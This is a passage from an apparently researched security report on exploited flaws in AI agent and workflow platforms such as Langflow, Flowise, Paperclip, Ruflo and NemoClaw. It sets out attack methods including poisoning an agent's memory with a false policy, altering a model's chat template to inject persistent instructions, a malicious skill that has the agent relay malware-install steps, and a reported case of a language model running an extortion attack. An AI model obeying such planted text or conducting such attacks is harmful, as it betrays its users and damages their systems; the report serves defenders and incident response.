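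UiPath, which makes automation software, had a different problem. Its LangGraph integration saves UiPath's own object types, and customers saw warnings about them each time they resumed a job. The company built a way to list permitted types, as the forum post *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* explains, but supplying any list switches the decoder to strict mode. If UiPath approved only its own types, the decoder would block its customers' types and return plain data instead of the objects they had saved. UiPath therefore had to either leave the unsafe default in place or risk breaking its customers' applications.

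Linux distributions add one more step because they package libraries themselves. NixOS's *LangGraph* entry tracks the decoder flaw across separate packages for three Python versions and several database types.

CrewAI's new version no longer includes the Code Interpreter, so developers who used it have to connect an external sandbox and change their code before upgrading. Those who delay keep the old tool and its fall-back, and until they upgrade they should make sure that Docker is running or turn code execution off. CrewAI was also slow to update its documentation, and the release notes show that it removed the tool from one set of examples only in version 1.15.19.

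The Git server is easier to update because its users generally add it to their editor or agent themselves. Copies of its code are harder to fix. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, called the server "the one developers are expected to copy", and a developer who copied the code before the fixes now has a server with the same flaws under a different name. Updating Anthropic's package does not fix that server, and searching the advisories for its name will not turn up the flaws.

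## Langflow and Flowise: flaws that attackers used on live servers

Most of the chains described so far are demonstrations by researchers, and no source names a victim. But attackers have exploited flaws in the two visual workflow builders, Langflow since at least April 2025 and Flowise since at least April 2026. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, which are vulnerable machines that security companies put on the internet as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so almost everything that reaches one is a probe or an attack.

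### Why a workflow builder runs other people's code

In Langflow, the boxes that make up a workflow contain Python code, and users can write their own. The server has to run that code for the workflow to do anything. As the security company TrendAI puts it, "executing user-defined logic is the product". Most web applications can refuse to run any code a visitor types, but Langflow can't, so its safety depends on who may submit code and what that code can reach.

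The login is therefore the main barrier. If an endpoint (an address at which a server accepts one kind of request) takes code without checking who sent it, anyone who can reach the server can run programs on it. If the code isn't sandboxed, the attacker doesn't need a sandbox escape as well. In another kind of application, the same missing check might leak only a few records.

Langflow also has a convenience setting, on by default, that logs visitors in automatically. This makes sense on a developer's laptop, where only one person can reach the program, but on a public server it lets strangers get the token that the protected endpoints require. TrendAI's analysts report seeing attackers get the token this way on their honeypots, seconds before they attacked.

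In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a report for VulnCheck, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity write that Langflow servers are often reachable from outside because Langflow lets owners share a workflow with people who haven't installed the software. These servers also store the keys for their workflows.

### The 2025 flaws and their successors

Langflow can check a user's code for errors before adding it to a workflow. To do this, it has Python process the code's function definitions, which runs some parts of them, so the check ran any commands an attacker had put in those parts. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint for this check didn't require a login. This flaw, CVE-2025-3248, has a severity score of 9.8. Its CVE entry appeared on April 7, 2025, and VulnCheck listed it as exploited five days later.

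Two later CVEs, CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-0770, involve the same endpoint and method of running code. TrendAI could not distinguish attacks on the three flaws in its traffic because the requests look alike. Which CVE applies depends on the server's version and whether the sender was logged in. Requiring a login had closed the endpoint to anonymous visitors, but logged-in users could still trigger the dangerous behaviour.

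According to ThreatCluster, which collects security news, an attacker could exploit CVE-2026-9198 by using the automatic login to gain administrator access and then running code through the same check. Unlike LangGraph's two flaws, this chain has a single CVE and a single score of 9.8, so operators who read the entry could see what the combined flaws allowed.

The other 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-34291, let attackers in through a user's browser because two settings were too loose. One allowed pages from any site to send requests to Langflow and read the replies, and the other let the browser attach the cookie that renews a user's login. If a logged-in user opened a hostile page, the page could obtain fresh tokens and use them to reach the endpoints that run code. CISA describes the combination as one flaw, in text copied in thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability*. It resembles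 the January attack on OpenClaw, in which the browser also carried an attacker's request to a server that trusted it.

The Hacker News (2026) dates the disclosure to December 2025 and gives a score of 9.4. The US National Vulnerability Database's score is 8.8.

### CVE-2026-33017: an attack within 20 hours

The owner of a Langflow workflow can publish it for visitors to run without an account. The endpoint that runs published workflows also accepted a workflow definition from the visitor, including any Python code in it, so a visitor could run arbitrary code on the server. Requiring a login would have defeated the endpoint's purpose. Instead, the endpoint should have refused the visitor's definition and used only the owner's.

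Langflow's developers published their advisory on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig, which sells software for detecting attacks on cloud systems, set up vulnerable Langflow servers with several cloud providers within hours. Its *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attempt came at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub at that point, but the advisory named the endpoint and explained how code got into it, which was enough for attackers to write their own.

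Sysdig divides the next ten hours into three phases:

1. From about hour 20, four addresses sent the same harmless test command to see whether the server would run it. They used a scanning tool called Nuclei, which works from prepared templates. The official collection had no template for this flaw, so somebody had probably written one privately.
2. From about hour 21, attackers with their own scripts looked through folders and checked which account they were using. One tried to download a further program from a server that was already waiting.
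3. From about hour 24, an attacker copied the server's environment variables, searched for databases and settings files, and read the files that held secrets.

Sysdig counted six source addresses in 48 hours, but they may represent only two attackers. Four of the addresses were scanning and probably belonged to one operator, and the other two sent stolen data to the same server.

The 20-hour figure is the time until the first attack on one of Sysdig's decoys. Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory, so someone may have attacked another server earlier. But the first request was only a test, and the theft of secrets began almost 25 hours after the advisory. Sysdig writes that the stolen credentials gave access to connected databases, but its evidence comes from the decoys and it names no organisation that lost data.

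Operators had no new stable version to install in those 20 hours. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* pointed them to a development build of version 1.9.0. The stable version came out on April 14, four weeks after the advisory, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). VPN Central's *CISA adds actively exploited Langflow flaw to KEV* reported that version 1.8.2 remained exploitable even though its release notes suggested it was safe.

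No stable release contained the fix until April 14, so cautious operators had to run a pre-release version, block the endpoint or turn off public workflows. Sysdig recommended the last two for anyone without a patch, and told operators of exposed servers to replace their keys. It also argued that detecting attacks as they happen becomes the main defence when patches take too long. Sysdig sells such detection, but the delay in the stable release supports its argument in this case.

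### What attackers did once they were in

Reiter and colleagues followed two attackers who got into VulnCheck's decoys, which are real, vulnerable copies of Langflow. The first exploited CVE-2026-5027, a file-upload flaw that let attackers write files anywhere on the server. Over about ten days from May 20, the attacker installed remote-control software, set a program to restart every hour, and ran a tool that collected credentials in about 20 seconds.

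The second attacker broke in on April 22 through CVE-2025-3248, a year after its disclosure, and later installed a cryptocurrency miner. In June this attacker turned off the system's audit log and used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install more software. The attacker then searched for new targets from the compromised machine and connected to one. The first flaw had already given the attacker control, so the two were not chained, and the second was useful only for installing more software.

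TrendAI's honeypots recorded 1,180 requests to the code-checking endpoint from 70 addresses between May 13, 2025, and July 31, 2026. Almost half (586) came from only three addresses and carried the settings of a single cryptocurrency-mining operation, which TrendAI named LF3, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. LF3's operator took over two of TrendAI's machines, one of them twice.

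Other attackers looked for keys to resell or use. In May, Sysdig watched an operator exploit CVE-2026-33017 for about 30 minutes and install a worker program to search for cloud and AI keys. The operator sent the program instructions through NATS, a messaging system that companies use to connect their own software, so defenders might not expect it to carry an attacker's commands.

The most unusual case is JADEPUFFER, which Sysdig named and reported on July 1. According to Sysdig, a language model ran the entire extortion attack. It entered an internet-facing Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw with a patch more than a year old, then moved on to its real target and attacked a database there. In a follow-up report, Sysdig describes the same operator returning to destroy trained AI models, which are expensive to rebuild. Brandefense (2026), another security company, points out that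 the original incident rests on a single vendor's report and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it.

### CVE-2026-55255: one operator with two separate attacks

CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in Langflow user run other users' workflows. Langflow can find a workflow by its name or by a long random ID. When a request used the name, Langflow checked that the workflow belonged to the sender, but it skipped this check for IDs. The workflow then ran with its owner's stored credentials.

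An attacker can't guess the workflow's ID and has to get it somewhere else. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker doing this on June 25, 2026, on a server that Sysdig was monitoring. The attacker requested the server's list of workflows, which included their IDs. Twenty seconds later, the attacker sent two requests that used an ID from that list to ask for the workflow's API keys.

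The same operator also used CVE-2026-33017 against this server, first on June 22 and then in about four waves on June 25, more than six hours after the two requests for keys. CVE-2026-33017 needs no login and gives control of the server by itself, and the attempt to run other people's workflows did not depend on it. That attempt chained the list that returned too much with the missing ownership check. Reports that attackers chained the two flaws stem from the operator's use of both on this server, but Clark's timeline doesn't support them.

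Clark does not report that the operator obtained any keys. The operator tried to run code that would download another program, but that program never reached the server. The operator's tools tried about five times without detecting the failure, and each wave followed the same order, so Clark concludes that this was a fixed script and not an AI agent. Any account of what the missing program would have done is a guess based on other attacks.

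On a server with one user, CVE-2026-55255 gives an attacker nothing beyond what CVE-2026-33017 already allows. It matters more on a hosted service with many customers, where the provider may confine each customer's code to a separate sandbox so that running code does not immediately expose anyone else. The missing ownership check lets an attacker run another customer's workflow without escaping the sandbox, because the service itself runs that workflow. The request is also harder to detect because it looks normal apart from the ID.

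Clark presents it as a paradox that attackers preferred a flaw with a score of 9.3 to one with a score of 9.9. According to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255*, the National Vulnerability Database added a score of 8.4 for the second flaw on July 8, which weakens the paradox because it ranks that flaw below the one attackers preferred. Clark also advises anyone assessing a flaw of this kind to include every endpoint that gives out the IDs, and that advice still holds.

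### Which Langflow flaws are in CISA's catalogue

Press reports disagree about how many Langflow flaws are in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and about which came first. CrowdSec, which collects attack data from its users' machines, counted six in the August 27, 2026 version. Reiter and colleagues list the same six and compare CISA's dates with those in VulnCheck's catalogue.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | VulnCheck's date | CISA's date |
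|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code through the code check without a login | April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through the endpoint for public workflows | March 19, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Take over a user's login from a hostile web page | January 23, 2026 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run other users' workflows | June 26, 2026 | July 7, 2026 |
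| CVE-2026-0770 | Run code through the code check | February 14, 2026 | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Log in automatically as an administrator and run code | August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |

CISA's data in MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code* confirm the date of the first entry. CVE-2026-55255 was the fourth Langflow flaw in the catalogue, and CVE-2025-3248 had been there for 14 months, so the news site Forkast was wrong to call CVE-2026-55255 the first agent-platform flaw listed.

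Counts of exploited Langflow flaws differ partly because people use different lists. VulnCheck counts 12, twice as many as CISA. In June, The Stack called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw that attackers had used in 2026, but by VulnCheck's dates it was the fifth. Reiter and colleagues had watched an attacker exploit that flaw in May, but CISA's catalogue still didn't include it in August.

An entry in the KEV catalogue is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but a missing entry is weak evidence that the flaw is safe. CISA listed CVE-2026-0770 more than five months after VulnCheck did, so operators who waited for CISA before updating would have been late.

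CISA also sets deadlines for US federal agencies to act on each entry. Agencies had three weeks for CVE-2025-3248, two weeks for CVE-2026-33017 and, according to NVD, three days for CVE-2026-9198. The CVE-2026-33017 deadline, which GCVE gives as April 8, fell six days before the stable release with the fix, so agencies had to protect the server some other way or stop using it.

The catalogue also lists flaws in AI infrastructure other than Langflow. In early September, CISA added seven flaws, including some in LiteLLM, which passes requests to different model services, and Kestra, which runs workflows, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

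### Flowise: a configuration field that ran as code

Flowise is similar to Langflow but uses JavaScript. One of its boxes, CustomMCP, connects a workflow to an outside MCP server using settings that the user types in. Flowise passed this text to a JavaScript function that evaluates its input as code, when it should have read the text as data. The code ran with all the permissions of the Flowise process, so it could access files and start other programs.

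This flaw, CVE-2025-59528, has the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Unlike Langflow's custom components, a settings field doesn't need to run code, so the developers could fix the flaw without removing a feature. They released the fix in Flowise 3.0.6 in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) dates the public CVE entry to September 22.

Sources disagree about whether an attacker needs credentials. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* calls the attack unauthenticated, and the CVSS score is based on the same assumption. Flowise's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, says that "only an API token is required". Requiring an ordinary account would lower the score only to 9.9, but it could make a larger difference in practice, because an attacker who needs a token can't just send the same request to every server on the internet.

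VulnCheck saw the first attack on April 6, 2026, according to besthub.dev's *Critical Flowise Flaw Enables Hackers to Compromise Thousands of AI Workflows*. That was 196 days after the CVE entry. The attacks came from a single Starlink satellite internet address, according to threatroad's *Your AI Agent Has More Access Than Your Employees*.

The evidence for successful break-ins is weaker than the headlines suggest. SecurityWeek describes the activity VulnCheck saw as attempts. GCVE records successful exploitation, but with 70% confidence, and noted on April 10 that CISA had not yet listed the flaw. The newsletter threatroad counts more than 12,000 Flowise servers on the internet, but that total probably includes patched servers, as with the OpenClaw scans.

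### The attacker's delay and the operator's delay

How long a server is in danger depends on how soon attackers use a flaw after it is published and how soon the operator installs the fix after it is released. Even slow attackers can succeed if the operator is slower, but fast ones can do little to a server that was fixed before the flaw was published.

| Flaw | Published | First observed attack | Attacker's delay |
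|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | March 17, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | 20 hours |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-55255 | June 19, 2026 | June 25, 2026 | 6 days |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33497 | March 20, 2026 | August 2026 | About 5 months |
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | September 22, 2025 | April 6, 2026 | About 6.5 months |

Even a perfect operator could not have relied on a stable update to protect against CVE-2026-33017. For CVE-2026-55255, Forkast reports that the developers merged the fix on April 22, for version 1.9.1, two months before the advisory, so people who updated routinely were protected before attackers could read about the flaw. Flowise's operators had both a fix and a public warning for more than six months, so any server the attacker could still exploit in April was vulnerable because its operator had delayed updating.

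CVE-2026-33497 is attractive to attackers even though exploitation started slowly. A visitor could make Langflow's profile-picture endpoint return other files, including the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key can create a valid administrator token and then run code through Langflow's normal features. CrowdSec stresses that stealing the key takes one request. Taking control of the server still requires a chain of steps, because the later ones need the login that the stolen key provides.

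CrowdSec reported little activity involving this flaw until someone added a public Nuclei template on July 13. It saw its first matching request on August 19 and counted 275 source addresses by the end of the month. The template may explain the increase, since it lets people attack without understanding the advisory. But CrowdSec's detection rule only went live on August 3, so it could not have counted earlier requests, and VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited on August 11.

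The same problem affects the contrast between 20 hours and six and a half months. Sysdig set up decoys for CVE-2026-33017 on the day of the advisory, but none of the accounts of the Flowise attack gives the date when VulnCheck began watching for it. Some of the difference could come from when the defenders started looking, and some from the need for a token and the lower attention Flowise received.

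Sensor data has other limits. CrowdSec notes that its figures count attempts and cannot confirm that any succeeded. One person can also use many addresses, and 157 of the 251 addresses CrowdSec examined were in a single Amazon data-centre region in Dublin. Decoys that run real software can confirm a successful attack, and Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attacks using three Langflow flaws. But those decoys were deliberately vulnerable, so although they show what attackers try and do next, they cannot show how many companies left a server unpatched.

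Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of Langflow hosts that were still reachable and vulnerable in the summer of 2026. Clark mentions about 7,000 servers under attack through CVE-2026-33017, but that figure may include servers that attackers contacted but didn't take over. Posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) show that attackers were still using the first Langflow flaw against a VulnCheck decoy in November 2026, 19 months after its disclosure. Their continued attempts suggest that some operators still hadn't updated.

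Langflow's operators have also had to update repeatedly. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported at the start of September that attackers had begun using CVE-2026-0768. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described further attempts to run code on Langflow servers. On October 28, IBM, which now owns Langflow, announced four more flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *Langflow*). Two have severity scores of 9.8, and attackers can exploit them without an account. They affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, including those that operators had installed to fix the earlier flaws. Only version 1.13.0 is safe from them, and IBM offered no workaround.

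One of the other two flaws again involves a model, Langflow's built-in assistant. A user with few permissions can get the assistant to write a component containing operating-system commands and submit it to the server, which gives that user another way to run code.

Keeping a workflow builder off the public internet, or behind a separate login, would have blocked most of the attacks recorded here, even if the software was out of date. It would not reliably have stopped attacks that used CVE-2025-34291, because a user who opens the attacker's web page may be using a browser that already has access to the private server.

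## Paperclip, Ruflo and NemoClaw: takeover without a login and tampering that outlasts the patch

Paperclip, which organizes agents like a company's staff, had a login, but anyone could create an account and use it to run commands on the server. Ruflo, which coordinates groups of coding agents, offered all its tools at an address that required no login. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, let a web page alter the model behind the agent. In Ruflo and NemoClaw, researchers also changed what the agent or model would read in later sessions, and installing the fix does not undo those changes.

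### Paperclip: from sign-up to commands on the server

Paperclip groups agents into "companies", each with its own tasks and settings, and one installation can host several. An agent's settings name an adapter, which connects the agent to the environment where it works. The process adapter is designed to start whatever program the settings specify, so anyone who can create an agent that uses it and wake that agent can run commands with the permissions of the Paperclip server.

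Layani, in *Breaking the Paperclip*, describes how a stranger could get that far (CVE-2026-41679, score 10.0). Layani works for Oasis Security, Luz's employer. The attack worked on any server the attacker could reach that ran in "authenticated" mode, where users sign in, with the default registration settings:

1. The attacker signs up. Paperclip required neither an invitation nor a verified e-mail address.
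2. The attacker requests a lasting key with "board" permissions, meant for a command-line program, and approves the request from the new account. Paperclip did not require a second person.
3. With this key, the attacker imports a company from a prepared bundle, which defines an agent that uses the process adapter and contains the command to run.
4. The attacker, now a member of the imported company, wakes the agent, and the server runs the command.

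The decisive mistake was letting anyone with board permissions import a company, complete with working agents, when only an administrator of the whole installation could create one directly. According to Layani, Paperclip treated an import as moving data, when it was installing something that could run. OpenClaw's gateway had a similar gap with session resets.

Paperclip now lets only administrators import a new company. It still allows open sign-up because it relies on this to bring in users. Verifying e-mail addresses would have done little to prevent the attack, since attackers can verify their own. Requiring a second approver for the key would have stopped the attack one step earlier and protected any other function that relied on board permissions.

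Attackers could also get a command into an agent's settings without a company import, through a separate flaw that GitLab lists as CVE-2026-41208. The server passes one of these settings to the shell when it prepares the agent's workspace. An attacker needed only an agent's credential to put a command there, so a compromised agent could take over the host.

Layani also found several endpoints with missing access checks, which together have a score of 8.3. One returned data from an agent's run to anyone who had the run's ID, even if the run belonged to another company. Another exposed the server's version and mode to strangers, which would help an attacker choose targets. Paperclip's shared login code let anonymous requests through and relied on each endpoint to reject them, so an endpoint was open if a developer forgot to add its check.

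### A web page with an administrator's permissions

In "local_trusted" mode, the default for developers, Paperclip listens only on the loopback address and treats every request as coming from the administrator. Websites can still reach a local address, as the January attack on OpenClaw showed. That attack used a WebSocket connection, which the same-origin policy does not cover. The policy does cover Paperclip's ordinary web interface, so Layani used DNS rebinding to let a hostile page get around it.

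DNS translates host names into network addresses. Browsers apply the same-origin policy to the host name, not the address. In Layani's demonstration, the attacker's host name resolved to two addresses, one for the attacker's server and one for the victim's own machine. The browser loaded a page from the attacker's server, which then stopped responding, so the browser tried the other address and reached Paperclip. Because the host name had not changed, the browser let the page's script read Paperclip's replies. Without an account or key, the script imported a company and woke its agent.

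The requests still carried the attacker's host name, which legitimate local software would have no reason to use. Paperclip did not check the name in this mode, but it now does and rejects such requests before they reach any of its functions. The developers also restricted the process adapter in some imports, and newly imported agents can now be held for approval. The flaw's score is 9.6.

### Which Paperclip version is safe

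Paperclip's three advisories came out on April 10, April 16 and July 22, 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) gives the April 10 date for the import flaw. Oasis published Layani's report on all three on August 4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*. Operators who first heard of the import flaw then learned of it almost four months after its advisory.

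They would also have found conflicting information about which version to install. The description in the official entry, reproduced in GCVE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026), gives 2026.416.0 as the fixed version, as does Layani, but the entry lists only versions before 2026.410.0 as affected. A scanner that relies on that list could report a server running 2026.410.0 as safe even though a stranger can still take it over. Operators should treat every version before 2026.416.0 as vulnerable.

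Paperclip's version numbers look like dates. If they are, the fixed version came out six days after the advisory, in which the discoverer mentioned having a fully automated attack script.

Layani and Infosecurity Magazine both give 0.3.1 as the fixed version for the DNS rebinding flaw. But Layani also says the host-name check came after version 2026.416.0. A scanner that compares version numbers would rank 0.3.1 below every date-style version, so it would count all of those versions as fixed, including any that lack the check. Operators can avoid this by installing a current release instead of the lowest version that an advisory calls safe.

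Attackers may also have exploited the import flaw. On April 23, CISA recorded only demonstration code but judged that the attack could be automated. On August 17, thirteen days after Oasis's report, the EU's network of national incident-response teams listed the flaw as exploited. GCVE reproduces the listing, which gives 75% confidence that exploitation succeeded but includes no details of the victim, attacker or method.

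### Ruflo: 233 tools without a login

Many people start Ruflo from a ready-made Docker configuration, adding only their keys for model services. All tool calls, agent actions and memory operations then pass through a component called the MCP bridge. By default, the bridge accepted connections on every network interface and required no credentials. Noma Security found the flaw, CVE-2026-59726, and named it RufRoot.

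Ruflo's bridge offered 233 tools, including one that runs shell commands, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms*. A single request was therefore enough to execute code remotely, and the flaw has a severity score of 10.0. A firewall could still keep outsiders away from the bridge, according to Mote's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*. Ruflo had a list of forbidden commands but applied it only in "autopilot" mode, so direct requests bypassed it.

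The commands ran in the bridge's container rather than directly on the host. This isolation limited the damage less than it might have in another application, because the container held the keys for the model services and the bridge controlled the agents.

*RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026) describes an automated test that Noma ran against a default installation on an Amazon cloud server. In eight steps, Noma listed the tools, ran commands, copied the keys, used them to start its own agents, altered the platform's memory, copied stored conversations, installed a backdoor and removed traces of the attack. The missing login already gave Noma access to the tools, so most of this was not an exploit chain in the strict sense, and requiring a login would have stopped all eight steps.

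The altered memory was in AgentDB, a store of patterns that influences what Ruflo's agents produce in later sessions. Noma planted a false compliance policy there that required agents to include an attacker's web address in every deployment script they wrote. These scripts install software on a company's servers, so a harmful address in one could spread the attack to machines that Ruflo could not reach.

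Noma reported the flaw on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo had a fix within 24 hours, as SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) confirms. The advisory followed on July 1 and Noma's full account on July 29. By default, version 3.16.3 limits the bridge to local connections, turns off the shell tool, requires a login for the database, and makes the container's file system read-only. If an operator opens the bridge to the network without setting a token, the bridge fails closed.

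From Callahan's description, Ruflo's bridge can apparently still run without a token if it listens only locally. Paperclip's local mode also assumed that local-only access was safe, and it was vulnerable to DNS rebinding. Ruflo's developers also added a list of websites whose pages are allowed to use the bridge, which may block that attack.

### NemoClaw: how isolating the agent exposed its model

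NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). NemoClaw puts the agent in an OpenShell sandbox. Owners who do not want to send their data to a commercial model can run a model on their own machine with Ollama, a separate program outside the sandbox.

Ollama has no login. It normally listens only on the loopback address and rejects requests that carry an unfamiliar host name, a check Paperclip lacked. But a sandboxed agent in a container cannot reach the host's loopback address, so NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on all network interfaces, which makes Ollama skip the host-name check.

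Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, showed that a website could then take control of Ollama through DNS rebinding (CVE-2026-65105). Ollama still compared the site sending a request with the host name in the request, but under DNS rebinding the attacker controls both, so they matched. Other devices on the same network could connect to Ollama directly. NemoClaw's installer reported that Ollama was running "on localhost", so owners had little reason to suspect either problem.

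Itach and Luz wanted to plant an instruction that would last. They could not use the model's built-in system prompt, the general instructions that come before a conversation, because OpenClaw replaces it with its own.

Itach and Luz used the chat template instead, which turns the separate messages a program sends to Ollama into the single text the model reads, with markers for who wrote each message. They kept the original template but made it add their instruction to every system prompt. The extra text appeared only after OpenClaw's request had reached Ollama, so the request itself was unchanged. The change affected every program that used the model and persisted across conversations.

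NVIDIA patched NemoClaw on August 25. Linux versions up to 0.0.25 are vulnerable, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). NVIDIA's description, in OpenCVE's *Unauthenticated Access to NVIDIA NemoClaw Inference Service* (2026), lists information disclosure and denial of service but not tampering. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) also lists the integrity impact as "none", which is hard to reconcile with a demonstration that rewrote part of the model's configuration.

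Changing that rating to "high" would raise the score only from 8.1 to 8.8. The omission matters more for recovery, because an owner who reads only the official entry has no reason to check the template after updating. The Ruflo entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail*, is more useful because it lists poisoning of the learning store among the possible effects.

### What researchers demonstrated and what they only warned of

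| Platform | Demonstrated | Warned of | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip | Commands on a server and on a developer's machine | Theft of source code and credentials, access to internal services | EU listing without details |
| Ruflo | Theft of keys and conversations, new agents, a backdoor, a false policy in memory | Altered answers for every later user | None on record in November 2026 |
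| NemoClaw | A harmless marker in the agent's reply | Insecure code, suppressed security warnings, leaked data | None reported at disclosure |

The evidence that planted text changes an agent's behaviour is stronger in the NemoClaw test than in the Ruflo test. Itach and Luz sent the agent the same prompt before and after the attack, and their marker appeared in the second reply. In Callahan's account of the Ruflo test, Noma planted the false policy, but no agent then wrote a script that followed it.

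However, printing a marker is an easy instruction for a model to follow. Itach and Luz warn that an attacker could make the agent write code with hidden weaknesses that pass a casual review, but they did not demonstrate this. A model might refuse such an instruction, follow it only sometimes or write code that a reviewer catches. OpenShell would still restrict what a manipulated agent could do on the host, but not in the accounts and services it was allowed to use.

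These warnings also come from companies with products to sell. Oasis sells controls on agents' access, and Itach and Luz conclude that this access determines how much damage a hijacked agent can do. Cyera, which had disclosed the Claw Chain flaws in OpenClaw, agreed in July to buy Oasis, reportedly for $1 billion.

NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports no known attacks on NemoClaw, but it covers only the period up to disclosure. OffSeq (2026), a vulnerability-tracking service, had found no reports of Ruflo being exploited when it checked its sources on November 21. But it lists an exploit that was added to the public collection Exploit-DB 125 days after the CVE entry.

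### Why altered memory is harder to find than a backdoor

An ordinary backdoor is a program, account or scheduled job that lets an attacker back in. Investigators can look for unfamiliar files, unknown processes or connections to strange addresses. A false memory entry, however, is only text in a database that is supposed to change as the agent works. The attacker does not have to return, because the agent carries out the instruction with its own permissions while doing a task for a legitimate user, and its logs may show only normal work.

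Mote points out that the platform may also have summarised a malicious entry, copied it or merged it with others. Deleting the original leaves these versions in place, and even a long search may not prove that none remain. Someone who knew a company's real rules would probably recognise Noma's false policy, but might miss an entry that merely recommended one software package over another.

An attacker may not need to break in to tamper with an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a threat model by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Investigators would find no stolen password or suspicious login to help them work out when the tampering began.

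A changed chat template is easier to find than changed memory, because memory has no official original to compare it with. Ollama shows a model's template on request, which is how an attacker gets the original to modify. An owner can make the same request and compare the result with the publisher's version. A template should stay the same unless somebody deliberately changes it, so any unexplained difference is suspicious. Itach and Luz write that a client cannot detect a changed template, which is true of a program that only sends messages and reads replies.

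### Recovery after a takeover

Ruflo's advisory, which Mote quotes, warns that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning". Operators first need to block access to the bridge and its database and install the fix, since an attacker who still has access could steal new keys or change the memory again.

They then need to replace the keys for model services and revoke the old ones, because a copied key works from any machine, even after Ruflo is patched. GajShield, another security vendor, recommends doing the same for every secret the platform could reach and checking the systems connected to it.

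Noma also recommends rebuilding the containers from a clean image, which removes programs that the attacker installed there. This does not clean the memory, because AgentDB keeps its entries across updates. To clean the memory, the operator has to find and delete the false entries, restore a backup or start with an empty store.

A backup helps only if it is older than the intrusion, which may be hard to date because an attacker can remove traces, as Noma's test did. A server that was open from the day it was installed may have no trustworthy backup. Emptying the agents' memory is safer but also deletes everything useful they had saved. GajShield advises resetting any memory that the operator cannot show to be intact. Mote, who writes for the security-testing company Synack, also prefers a clean rebuild in that case but argues that this cannot become the normal response. Mote wants platforms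 to record where each entry came from and keep earlier versions, so that operators can undo specific changes.

Cleaning the memory does not fix what the agents have already produced. If an agent put the attacker's address in a deployment script, the script stays dangerous after the memory entry is deleted. Operators therefore also have to review the code and settings that agents wrote between the intrusion and the clean-up.

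Updating NemoClaw closes the route from the web page to Ollama but does not restore a template that an attacker has already changed. Owners should check the templates of all their local models for changes or download the models again. This includes models that OpenClaw does not use, because the attacker had access to those too.

Paperclip's fix controls who can import a new company, but Layani does not describe it as removing companies that attackers had already imported. Anyone with access to a company could wake its agents, so here too an attacker who broke in before the update might still be able to run commands after it. Operators who ran a vulnerable server should find and delete any companies, agents, user accounts and board keys that nobody recognises.

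## Malicious skills and hostile text: how an attack on an agent begins

Claw Chain, the attack on the MCP Git server and the second route into OpenClaw all work only if the attacker can already influence the agent. An attacker can gain that influence by publishing a skill that people install, or by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The first method is well documented, because researchers found hundreds of malicious skills soon after OpenClaw became popular. The second clearly works too, but it is harder to say how often, because most tests measure something slightly different.

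### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. One skill, `yahoofinance`, supposedly fetched stock data. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, its publisher wrote that it would not work until the user installed a separate utility. Windows users were told to download an archive and run the program inside, and Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site into their terminal. Both routes led to malware, and the skill had no finance functions.

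The attack needed no software bug. OpenClaw treated the skill's text as trusted, as it did with any skill. It did not check a signature or mark the text as a stranger's, so the model had no reliable way to distinguish it from the owner's instructions. The agent passed on the request to install the utility, and an owner who trusted the agent would carry it out. OpenClaw's approval prompts and sandbox did not apply, because a person ran the program.

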